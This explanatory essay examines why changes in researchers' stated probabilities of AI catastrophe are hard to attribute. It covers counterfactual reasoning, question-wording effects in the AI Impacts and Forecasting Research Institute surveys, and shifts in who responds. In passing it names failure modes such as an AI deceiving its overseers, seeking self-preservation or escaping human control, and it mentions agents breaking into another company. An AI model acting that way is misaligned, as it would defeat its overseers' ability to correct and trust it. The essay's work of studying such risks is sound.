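# Why it is hard to say what changed researchers' estimates of AI catastrophe

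## What it means to explain a change in p(doom)

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that advanced artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Researchers, company heads and forecasters quote such figures in interviews and essays, and some revise them from year to year. A researcher might say 5% one year and 15% the next, and credit the rise to a new AI model released in between. She may well be right, but her explanation is hard to check because a stated figure can rise in several ways, and some of them involve neither the model nor any change in what she believes.

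### What the number refers to

A person's credence in a claim is their degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability. It can differ from their stated estimate, which is the number they report. For AI catastrophe, the credence behind the number may be quite vague. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. But he also told CNN, as reported in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), that anybody who offers such probabilities is making a wild guess from gut feeling.

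People who give a p(doom) also estimate different events. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists estimates from several well-known figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems act as people intend, gave more than 10% for human extinction within the next decade. Hinton's range also concerned extinction, but the article gave no deadline for it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% for things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that people survive. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, by the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), counts only extinction.

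Estimates differ further depending on whether doom includes disempowerment, in which people permanently lose control of their future but may go on living. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, wrote that he expects humanity to lose control for good if it builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without more robust alignment. He wrote only that most people "could" die as a result. A reader would infer a high p(doom) from that statement if they count disempowerment as doom, but might infer a much lower one if they count only extinction.

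Deadlines vary as much as events do. Some people mean by 2100 and others mean ever. In *p(doom)*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes the term to mean extinction soon, "say in the next hundred years", and points out that with no deadline the probability of human extinction is one, since the universe will end. The deadline can also change within an article. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives a risk of more than 10% "this decade", which had about four years left, but the text below it gives Hubinger's period as the next decade.

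Any estimate of the chance of catastrophe by a given date depends on two further quantities. One is a timeline, a person's probability distribution over when a given level of AI will arrive. The other is conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe if that AI is built. Christiano's statement is about conditional risk, because it concerns what follows if someone builds superintelligence and leaves open whether or when anyone will. Beliefs about conditional risk depend on beliefs about failure modes, the specific ways an AI system could cause harm, such as deceiving its overseers.

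### Attribution as a comparison with what did not happen

To attribute part of a change to a cause is to say how much of it would not have happened without that cause. For the researcher who went from 5% to 15%, the new model's share is

*her estimate this year − the estimate she would have given this year had the model been absent and all else the same.*

The second quantity is easy to confuse with last year's 5%. If other news would have raised her estimate to 12% anyway, the model accounts for three points of the ten-point rise to 15%. If other news would have lowered her estimate to 3%, the model accounts for twelve points, more than the whole rise. She can't find the second quantity in her past estimates, because she never lived through the year without the model. She also can't forget the model and form her opinion afresh.

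Statisticians know this difficulty from medicine and law. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, Dawid and Musio (2021) distinguish what an intervention tends to do from whether it produced a particular outcome. Their example is a lawsuit by more than three thousand women who claimed that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, had given them diabetes. The court was prepared to consider that the highest dose could cause diabetes, but it did not accept that the drug had done so in either of the two test cases. Dawid and Musio observe that when a woman has taken the drug and developed diabetes, both events are known. It is still uncertain whether the drug caused the diabetes, and that uncertainty can be expressed only through a claim about what would have happened if she had not taken it.

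An experiment can show that something raised some researchers' estimates without showing whether it raised a particular researcher's. Suppose experimenters give a new model to a random half of several hundred researchers, and 30% of that half then raise their estimates by ten points or more, compared with 12% of the other half. The model clearly moved some people, but for any one researcher who used it and raised her estimate, the probability that the model was the cause could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. It would be 60% if the 30% included everyone who would have raised their estimates anyway, because the model would then have made no difference to 12 of every 30 who did. It would be 100% if the model caused all the rises among the 30% and prevented a different 12% from raising their estimates. A larger experiment of the same kind would not narrow this range because, as *Bounding the Probability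 of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) explains, each person reveals only one of the two possible responses. Data on the steps between cause and outcome can narrow it, though according to *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) the gain can be modest even under ideal conditions.

Explaining the change also requires deciding what "absent" means. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, argue that choosing the relevant comparison may be a matter of policy as much as of science. The AI model the researcher tried could be absent because its maker never trained it, or because she never tried it. If a rival would have released a similar model a month later, the first kind of absence would make little difference to her estimate, but the second might make a large one.

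"All else the same" is no easier to define. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a familiar pattern in which a company releases a better model, people try it, and many become more worried about AI. He notes that they may also see other evidence, such as experts signing letters and quitting their jobs. If the model prompted some of those resignations, an analyst must decide whether to count them as part of its effect.

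Gowers's account shows how close together in time the possible causes of a change can be. For years climate change had worried him more than AI. Within a few weeks in 2026 he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, resolved to think harder about extinction, learned disturbing details of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, and read a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. He writes that he finds it hard to separate what he has read from what he has worked out for himself. He gives no before-and-after probability, but even if he did, his memory of the period would not be enough to divide the difference among those four influences.

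### An account of the reported change

Before anyone divides up a change in belief, they need to know how much of the reported change was a change in belief at all. The possibilities fit on one line:

*reported change = change in credence + change in question + change in who answers + change in willingness to report + noise*

The line separates the possible sources of a change but doesn't imply that any one of them is usually large. The researcher's credence may have risen. She may have answered about extinction the first time and about extinction or disempowerment the second, or the question may have been worded differently. Who answers can't change when one person is asked twice, but in a survey that draws new respondents each time, it could account for the entire change in the average. Willingness to report changes if she privately held 12% last year but said 5% because a higher figure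 would have sounded eccentric, and now says 12%. Noise is the variation in the answers she would give on different days with the same beliefs. The terms can also cancel, so her answer may stay at 5% even though she has changed her mind.

Noise is an especially likely explanation for a change when the estimates are small and loosely held. In the post *My AI vibes are shifting*, the writer reports a fall from 5% to "like 1%", describes the figures as a matter of feel, and says the whole piece took about half an hour. The writer may well have become less worried, but it is less clear that the worry fell to a fifth of its earlier level.

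The change in credence then has to be divided among its causes, and most people have no procedure for doing this. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these probabilities, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast policymakers see, do not come from a validated model or method. Its argument is about using the numbers in policy, but the lack of a model also makes attribution harder. An analyst can test how much an input matters to an explicit model by removing it and rerunning the calculation, which isn't possible with a gut feeling.

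A partial exception is *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Its writer had published a figure of 3.38% a year earlier and shows the arithmetic behind the new one. The starting point is an "inside view", built by giving probabilities to eleven claims that would each block catastrophe, such as that AI developers will solve the problem of controlling superintelligence. This inside view rose only from 37.5% to 42.22%. The previous year the writer had then cut it more than tenfold, citing the long record of failed doomsday predictions, the low estimates of superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) and the apparent calm of industry and government insiders. In 2026 the writer dropped the first and last of these adjustments and gave the superforecasters' figure of 0.88% a weight of 60%:

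*0.88 + 0.4 × (42.22 − 0.88) = 17.42*

The writer concludes that most of the increase came from the changed method and a modest part from new evidence. A rough reconstruction, which treats last year's cut as a single multiplier on the odds, supports this. Applying the old method to the new inside view gives about 4.1%, a rise of 0.7 points. Applying the new method to the old inside view gives about 15.5%, a rise of 12.1 points. These rises add up to just under 13 points, but the actual rise was 14. The remainder comes from the two changes acting together, because the new method passes more of any change in the inside view through to the final figure. The contribution of the new evidence on the eleven claims therefore depends on the order of the changes. It is 0.7 points if the evidence is changed first and 1.9 points if it is changed last; both answers are correct, and averaging them is a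 convention.

Even in this unusually open case, the effects of evidence and method are hard to separate cleanly. The writer stopped deferring to insiders partly on reflection and partly because AI companies had begun to speak openly about catastrophe during the year, so the "method" share includes the effect of some new evidence. The superforecasters' 0.88% also refers to a different event, the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

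### Better machines or newly named dangers

People often treat two explanations for a real change in credence as competing. One is capability progress, meaning that AI systems became more powerful, or did so sooner than the person expected. The other is that the person learned of a failure mode they had not considered or taken seriously, and that now has a name and a mechanism. A researcher who credits "a new model" could mean either.

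The launch of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, prompted Marcus to raise his estimate, but by his account the model's capability was only a small part of the reason. In May 2025 he thought extinction by AI vanishingly unlikely. In July, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he put it at "maybe 3%", even though he judged Grok to be a long way from human-level general intelligence. He was alarmed that xAI could not stop the model from producing hateful output, and that Musk said he would like to be alive to see the outcome even if it turned out badly for humanity. This led Marcus to a scenario he had not previously weighed, in which one powerful and reckless person spreads poorly controlled AI and robots across the world.

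The two explanations can also depend on each other. One respondent to *How did LW update p(doom) after LLMs blew up?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, credits their change in estimate to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system can pursue any goal, including a harmful one. The same person had also come to see increasingly capable autonomous agents as only a matter of time. An AI system that is indifferent to human welfare is a small worry while it can do very little, and a very capable system is less worrying to someone who assumes that intelligence brings good motives. If a person changes their mind on both points in the same year, much of the increase may come from the combination.

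Survey evidence for the failure-mode explanation is suggestive but weak. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It means the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to seek the same intermediate ends, such as self-preservation. Experts more familiar with the term were somewhat less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Learning the concept might have raised their concern, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single AI safety fellowship. Field then randomly assigned readings, using three warnings about technology and, for comparison, a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly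 towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached that stage, and each read for a few minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect that builds over months.

The reason an estimate rose matters in practice, most obviously when AI progress slows. Someone whose estimate rose because machines improved faster than expected should lower it again if improvement stalls. Someone whose estimate rose because of a failure mode has less reason to lower it, though a slowdown does allow more time to prepare. That person should be reassured by evidence that the failure does not occur or that engineers can prevent it.

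After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, declared that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". A journalist then interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that most had lengthened their timelines slightly but remained as committed to their cause as before. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". People would respond this way if their worry rested mainly on failure modes, but they might also do so if they had defended a position in public for years and didn't want to retreat from it. We can't tell from the interviews which explanation is right.

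## How the wording of a question changes the answer

A reported p(doom) can change because the question changed. Survey researchers can measure this by randomly assigning each respondent one of two versions of a question. Suppose 2,000 researchers take part and half see each version. Because the two groups were chosen by chance, they should hold almost the same beliefs on average before reading the question. If one group then answers 16% on average and the other 19%, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, the survey team can attribute the difference to the wording. A framing effect is a difference caused by the words of the question or the form the answer must take.

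The experiment doesn't show which version of the question gets answers closer to what people believe, and some respondents may have had no settled belief until they read it. Because each respondent sees only one version, the experiment also can't show how much the wording changed any one person's answer.

### Dates for what looks like one event

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, builds experiments of this kind into its surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of its October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The forecasts are now three years old, but the comparisons between wordings are still informative.

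Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others when "full automation of labor" (FAOL) would be feasible, meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They told both groups to consider what machines could do and to ignore whether anyone would adopt them. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year was 2047 for HLMI, with 1,714 respondents, and 2116 for FAOL, with 774.

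The 69-year gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, 2047) and full automation of labor (FAOL, 2116) is surprising because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. The gap also affects estimates of danger by a given date. Someone estimating the risk before 2100 would consider about 50 years of possible harm from such machines if they expected them in 2047, but might consider none if they expected them in 2116.

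Grace and colleagues do not know what produced the gap, and the two questions differed in more than one word. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon's job may well give a later date than someone who has thought about "tasks" in general. Respondents may also have read "occupations" as including physical work, or ignored the instruction about adoption. The experiment therefore shows only the combined effect of these differences, and part of that effect may reflect a real difference between the two events as respondents understood them.

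The survey also used two wordings for the same event. Half the respondents estimated the probability of HLMI by given dates, such as 10, 20 or 40 years away. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. Their headline date was 2047, but it would have been about 2057 if they had used only the first version and about 2040 if they had used only the second. The 17-year difference between the versions is also larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast had moved since the previous survey.

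Some changes in wording have no detectable effect. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues used fixed-date and fixed-probability questions to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have experiences of its own (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They found no significant difference between the two versions (p = .882), although respondents who had to supply years could not answer "never", which complicates the comparison. In the AI Impacts survey, adding work on biased AI to the examples of safety research made no detectable difference to how strongly respondents wanted society to prioritise such research. An analyst therefore can't use the factor of two from the HLMI question to correct answers to other questions.

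### Four questions about extinction

The AI Impacts survey also included three versions of a question about catastrophe, which were again randomly assigned. Respondents estimated the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed only in the cause and the deadline.

| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Respondents | Mean | Median |
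|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Adding a deadline should lower an estimate or leave it unchanged. The mean was 1.8 points lower with the deadline, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Oddly, the median estimate for extinction from loss of control was twice as high as the one for extinction from AI advances in general, and the mean was 3.2 points higher. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall, which also includes cases such as somebody using an obedient AI system to design a weapon.

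Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two means. The published standard deviations imply that the gap is about 2.7 times the size that chance alone would typically produce (its standard error). The 2022 survey, with far fewer respondents, had also found a higher mean for loss of control (20.5% against 15.7%) and the same two medians. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But if everyone would have answered both versions coherently, two large random groups should not have produced a higher mean for loss of control.

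One possible explanation is the conjunction fallacy, a tendency to judge a specific story more probable than the general claim that contains it. The phrase "human inability to control" AI gives people a mechanism they can picture, unlike "future AI advances". Alternatively, some respondents may have estimated how likely extinction would be if humans lost control of AI. That conditional risk could coherently be higher than the overall risk. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

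The doubling of the median also makes the effect look larger than it was. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median tends to stay at 5% until half the respondents give 10% or more, and then it jumps to 10%. The share giving at least 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% across the three versions, and that difference of about ten percentage points was enough to double the median.

Nearly all respondents also answered a fourth question, which told them to assume that HLMI would exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9%, lower than the means for the other three questions. "Extremely bad" should cover at least as much as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and assuming that HLMI arrives should, if anything, raise the risk. The format probably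 explains part of the difference, because respondents who must also give shares to four other outcomes have less left for the worst one.

AI Impacts treats the four questions as a test of robustness. Its *FAQ* on the survey's methods points out that every median was 5% or 10%, and reasons that anyone who gives 5% within a century should give at least 5% with no deadline. It therefore puts the median researcher's estimate of extinction or something similar at 5% or more. This is a good argument for a lower bound on the median, at least for questions that ask for a percentage. It is less reassuring about the means, which ranged from 9% to 19.4%. That whole difference arose between questions that many of the same people answered in one sitting, but if the mean had risen as much between two yearly surveys, people would have looked for an event that caused it.

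### Percentages and odds

All four questions asked for a percentage and offered nothing to compare it with. A survey that changed both features produced a far larger effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of various disasters. The median expert put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

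In a follow-up survey of people from the same group, the institute first showed respondents ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning at some point in life, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming president of the United States. Respondents then filled in the X in "1-in-X" for each risk. The median for extinction by 2100 was now 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller than 5%. For extinction caused by AI, it was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller than 2% and 100 times smaller than the probability given for being killed by lightning.

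The examples and the form of the answer changed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered. The second survey also came later, and its respondents had encountered the subject before. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about the likely cause. One suspected the odds, since people mostly see odds used for rare events such as lottery wins, and percentages for things like elections. Another suspected the examples, and proposed a test in which some respondents would see the same rare events written as percentages, while others would see odds alongside ordinary events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or a lifetime risk of dying in a car accident (1 in 100). Randomly assigning respondents to those versions would help separate the two effects.

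The result also doesn't show how experts would respond. An institute staff member, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it was probably smaller among the tournament's participants because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are more practised with probabilities. This is plausible, but an effect much smaller than a factor of 600,000 could still be enormous. If asking for odds and giving examples cut the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000, as one reader imagined, their 1% would become 1 in 100,000.

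AI Impacts doubts that its respondents' 5% stands for a tiny probability. Someone whose real guess was 0.0001%, but who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to read as confused attempts at a tiny number. AI Impacts also notes that the effect had, to its knowledge, appeared only once, and that nobody has shown that the odds reflect people's beliefs better than the percentages do. Finally, it argues that if examples of rare events reveal what people really believe, then people who think harder about AI risk should give lower estimates, because they will come across such examples. In the survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher estimates.

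The point about whole numbers addresses rounding, but a scale from 0 to 100 may still make 5% feel like a small number. The point about reflection is weaker than it looks because, as Grace and colleagues warn, people who are already concerned have more reason to think about the subject. The stable medians don't show whether percentages affect the answers, since every version of the AI Impacts survey used them. An experiment in which half of a sample of AI researchers answered in odds would be much more informative.

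### A share of votes reported as a probability

Even when the wording of a question stays fixed, a report of the answers can misstate what was asked. This happened in 2025 with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up to collect forecasts from experts over several years. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. It had actually asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

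A forecast of votes is different from a probability, as two imaginary forecasters show. Ana thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 70% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't, because impressive demonstrations will sway them. Ben thinks rapid progress has a 40% chance, but he expects a cautious panel, with 55% choosing "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. Their expected shares are:

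*Ana: 0.10 × 70 + 0.90 × 20 = 25*

*Ben: 0.40 × 55 + 0.60 × 5 = 25*

Both should answer 25%, although Ben thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as Ana does. This is because LEAP's scoring rule penalises the square of the error, which makes the expected share the best answer. If the rule penalised the absolute error instead, the best answer would be each forecaster's median, which is 20% for Ana and 5% for Ben.

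The criticism began with *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a 2025 forum post by Yarrow Bouchard. A forum writer known as titotal then identified three different questions in the report and questionnaire. The text of the report gave the probability of rapid progress, a footnote described the probability that panelists would choose "rapid", and the questionnaire asked what share of panelists would choose it. Titotal argued that if the report mixed up the three, respondents probably did too, especially as the scenarios ran to more than three pages. One respondent, a superforecaster, admitted that he had confused them.

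Members of the institute defended the design on the grounds that nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" objectively, because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether it happened. A panel vote gives a definite result, so the institute can check forecasts and reward accuracy. Ezra Karger of the institute added that a forecast of the panel's verdict is useful even from a respondent who would call progress rapid whatever happened. He also said that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings because each rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted this as fair. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The corrected report describes the question properly, but it can't show which question each respondent had in mind.

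Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow one, AI handled about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and household robots loaded dishwashers in some homes. No scenario described AI stalling, even though some respondents might have expected that, and the high starting point might have raised other answers. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" already covered slower futures, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. Because there was only one set of scenarios, the size of any such effect is unknown. The author said that the institute was testing framing effects within LEAP.

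### Questions that presuppose the threat

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich raised a more basic objection, that the AI Impacts survey's questions presuppose the threat. Asking for the chance that AI causes extinction treats extinction as something AI might do. Respondents who find the idea confused, or who think it deserves no more attention than a thousand other remote possibilities, can say so only by writing zero. Many people hesitate to write zero for anything, and to them 1% or 5% may feel like a modest answer.

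The fourth AI Impacts question is relevant to Dietterich's objection because it gave extinction as an example of the worst of five outcomes instead of asking about it directly. Its mean answer was 9%, well below the 14.4% to 19.4% for the direct questions, as the objection would predict. But its median was still 5%, so the direct questions' focus on extinction can't explain all of the typical answer. The fourth question also introduced its own presupposition by having respondents assume that HLMI would be built, so anyone who thinks HLMI impossible had to estimate the consequences of an event they don't expect.

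AI Impacts has replied to a related worry, that unconcerned researchers abandon the survey when they see its topic. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and half the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation before any question mentioned extinction. This is good evidence that researchers did not quit in large numbers, but it is less relevant to Dietterich's objection, because people can finish a questionnaire while accepting premises they would not have chosen. A better test would be to ask a random half of respondents an open question about AI's long-run effects and count how many mention extinction unprompted.

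### When a wording effect cancels

A wording that distorts every estimate need not distort a change. Suppose a question adds four points to whatever a person believes. Her credence is 5% one year and 8% the next, so she reports 9% and then 12%. Both reports are wrong, but the reported rise of three points is right:

*(8 + 4) − (5 + 4) = 8 − 5*

Asking the same question in every survey can keep the effect of its wording out of the measured change, and AI Impacts says it can report changes accurately because its surveys ask near-identical questions. Subtracting one survey's estimate from another's cancels that effect only if the wording is the same in both surveys and adds the same number of points each time.

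When a question's wording changes between surveys, the difference in answers includes the effect of the new wording. If one survey had asked about extinction from "future AI advances" and the next about extinction from "human inability to control" AI, the 2023 figures suggest that the mean would have risen from 16.2% to 19.4% and the median would have doubled, even if no one's beliefs had changed.

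A question's wording may also multiply answers instead of adding to them. If it doubles them, a rise in credence from 3% to 6% is reported as a rise from 6% to 12%. The reported change is six points instead of three, but the ratio is unchanged because both figures doubled. The size of the reported change can vary far more between percentages and odds. If the graduates' concern about AI doubled, their median in percentages would rise from 2% to 4%. Their median in odds would rise from 1 in 30 million to 1 in 15 million, which is about three millionths of a percentage point.

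The forecasts for HLMI and FAOL seem to have moved in proportion for a time. In both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, FAOL was a little under four times as far away as HLMI. So although the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier, the time remaining until each shrank by almost the same proportion. In 2016, FAOL had been only 2.7 times as far away, though fewer than a hundred people answered the FAOL question that year.

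Wording effects are hardest to account for when their size changes with the public debate. Suppose a question that mentions loss of control raises answers by five percentage points when few respondents have considered the idea. Two years later, after much news coverage, respondents already have the idea in mind, and the same wording adds only one point. If their credence has meanwhile risen from 5% to 9%, they report 10% both times, and the survey shows no change. The AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023 were conducted before and after ChatGPT's launch and two widely signed public letters about AI risk. Between the two surveys, the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the means for the two extinction questions asked in both years moved by about a point or less. At most one of these results can accurately show how concern about extinction changed.

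Keeping several versions of a question in every round, and assigning them at random, helps show whether the effect of wording has changed over time. If the gap between two versions changes by more than chance allows, the effect of at least one wording has changed, and a simple subtraction can't be trusted. A steady gap is weaker evidence that the effects have stayed the same, because two versions can share a distortion. If asking for a percentage inflates every answer, but inflates it less as people get used to thinking about AI risk, both versions will show the same decline even though nobody has become less worried.

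## Who answers, and how steady their answers are

Even if every survey used the same wording, the average answer could change because different people answered. Researchers draw a new sample each time in a repeated cross-section, whereas in a panel they go back to the same people and can see whether each person's answer has changed.

Suppose a field contains two kinds of researcher. The worried ones give catastrophe a 20% chance on average, and the unworried ones give it 2%. Worried researchers make up 40% of the sample in one survey and 60% in the next:

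*first survey: 0.40 × 20 + 0.60 × 2 = 9.2*

*second survey: 0.60 × 20 + 0.40 × 2 = 12.8*

The mean rises by 3.6 points although nobody has changed their mind. If most answers lie close to the two averages, the median jumps from about 2% to about 20%. The same results would appear if the same people had answered both times and a fifth of them had gone from unworried to worried. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with two cross-sections, but they could with a panel that followed the same people, because it would show either no change in anyone or a rise of about 18 points in one person out of five.

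Real groups can differ even more. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending an event at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, their mean probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Much of the gap is probably because the audience had chosen to attend. A small addition to the question, the use of ranges instead of exact numbers, and two more years of AI progress may also have contributed.

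### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run four cross-sectional surveys of AI researchers. Researchers answered the latest one in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, so they can't show how anyone reacted to the events of the past two years. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the new figures. The last column below shows the median probability that "future AI advances" will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, with no deadline.

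| Survey | Publication venues | Responses | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | Median for extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | somewhat above 15% | 2061 | not asked |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | about 17% | 2059 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 6 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

In 2016 AI Impacts asked only about "extremely bad" outcomes, and the median probability given for these was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports the 2022 survey's forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as 2060, a year later than Portfolio does.

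The extinction median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but as with the different wordings in 2023, this required only a modest shift in the answers. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents in 2024 gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 41% to 51% in 2023, depending on the version. The mean across the three versions rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%. If answers were as spread out in 2024 as in 2023, that rise is about twice its standard error, so chance alone is an unlikely but not negligible explanation. Chance here covers random variation in who answered, but not a lasting difference in the kind of researcher who did.

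The largest move in the HLMI date, from 2059 to 2047, came when AI Impacts changed whom it invited. In 2022 it invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, some of which cover a wider range of AI topics. AI Impacts notes that answers about existential risk stayed similar after the expansion, which suggests that the new venues had little effect on the extinction medians. They could still have brought in people who expect HLMI earlier. Recalculating the 2023 date from NeurIPS and ICML authors alone would remove this difference between the samples. The later move from 2047 to 2042 isn't affected, because AI Impacts used the same six venues both times.

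Who publishes at these venues also changes from year to year. The 2023 survey went to people who had published in 2022, and the 2024 survey went to people who had published in 2023. Newcomers to a growing field may think differently from the people already in it. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts found that 57.8% of all participants gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 48.0% of those who had spent 20 years or more in their field. Long experience may make people less worried, or those who entered the field decades ago may always have been less worried. In the second case, an influx of newcomers would raise the average even if nobody changed their mind.

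According to Portfolio, the people who ran the survey think it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies have published less and less at the six venues. If company researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, their growing absence would push the survey's date later and hide part of any real move towards earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite possibility, that surveys over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

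The combined forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the 2016 answers by taking the median of certain parameters of the respondents' curves, whereas the original analysis had averaged the curves. This moved the date for HLMI from 2061 to 2058. A later analysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, rates the effect of using medians on the combined forecast as high, but expresses very low confidence that they are an improvement. Comparing surveys from different years therefore requires combining the answers in the same way each year.

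### What checks for participation bias can miss

AI Impacts tried to keep worried researchers from being over-represented by writing to authors individually, paying them $50, and describing the topic of the 2023 survey only as "the future of AI progress". It also looked up personal details of many people who hadn't responded and compared them with the details of those who had. Grace and colleagues concluded that most groups responded at similar rates.

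Women were about 66% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. They made up only about a tenth of the population, so their effect on the results is limited. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond, but their views on extremely bad outcomes were close to everyone else's. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to respond. They expected HLMI sooner and their median estimates of extinction risk were higher, so the survey would probably have shown earlier dates and more concern if they had responded at the normal rate.

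AI Impacts also tested whether the 5% median came from people devoted to AI safety. Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was also 5%, which is strong evidence that safety advocates did not produce the result.

But these checks can miss differences of opinion between people who reply and people who don't. Two men of the same age, with degrees from the same university and similar publications, look alike in the records even if one thinks AI risk is nonsense and deletes the invitation while the other fears it and replies. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts replies that only about 15% of people who look at the questions leave without answering any. That low rate limits the bias from people who opened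 the survey and disliked the questions, but not the bias from people who ignored the email.

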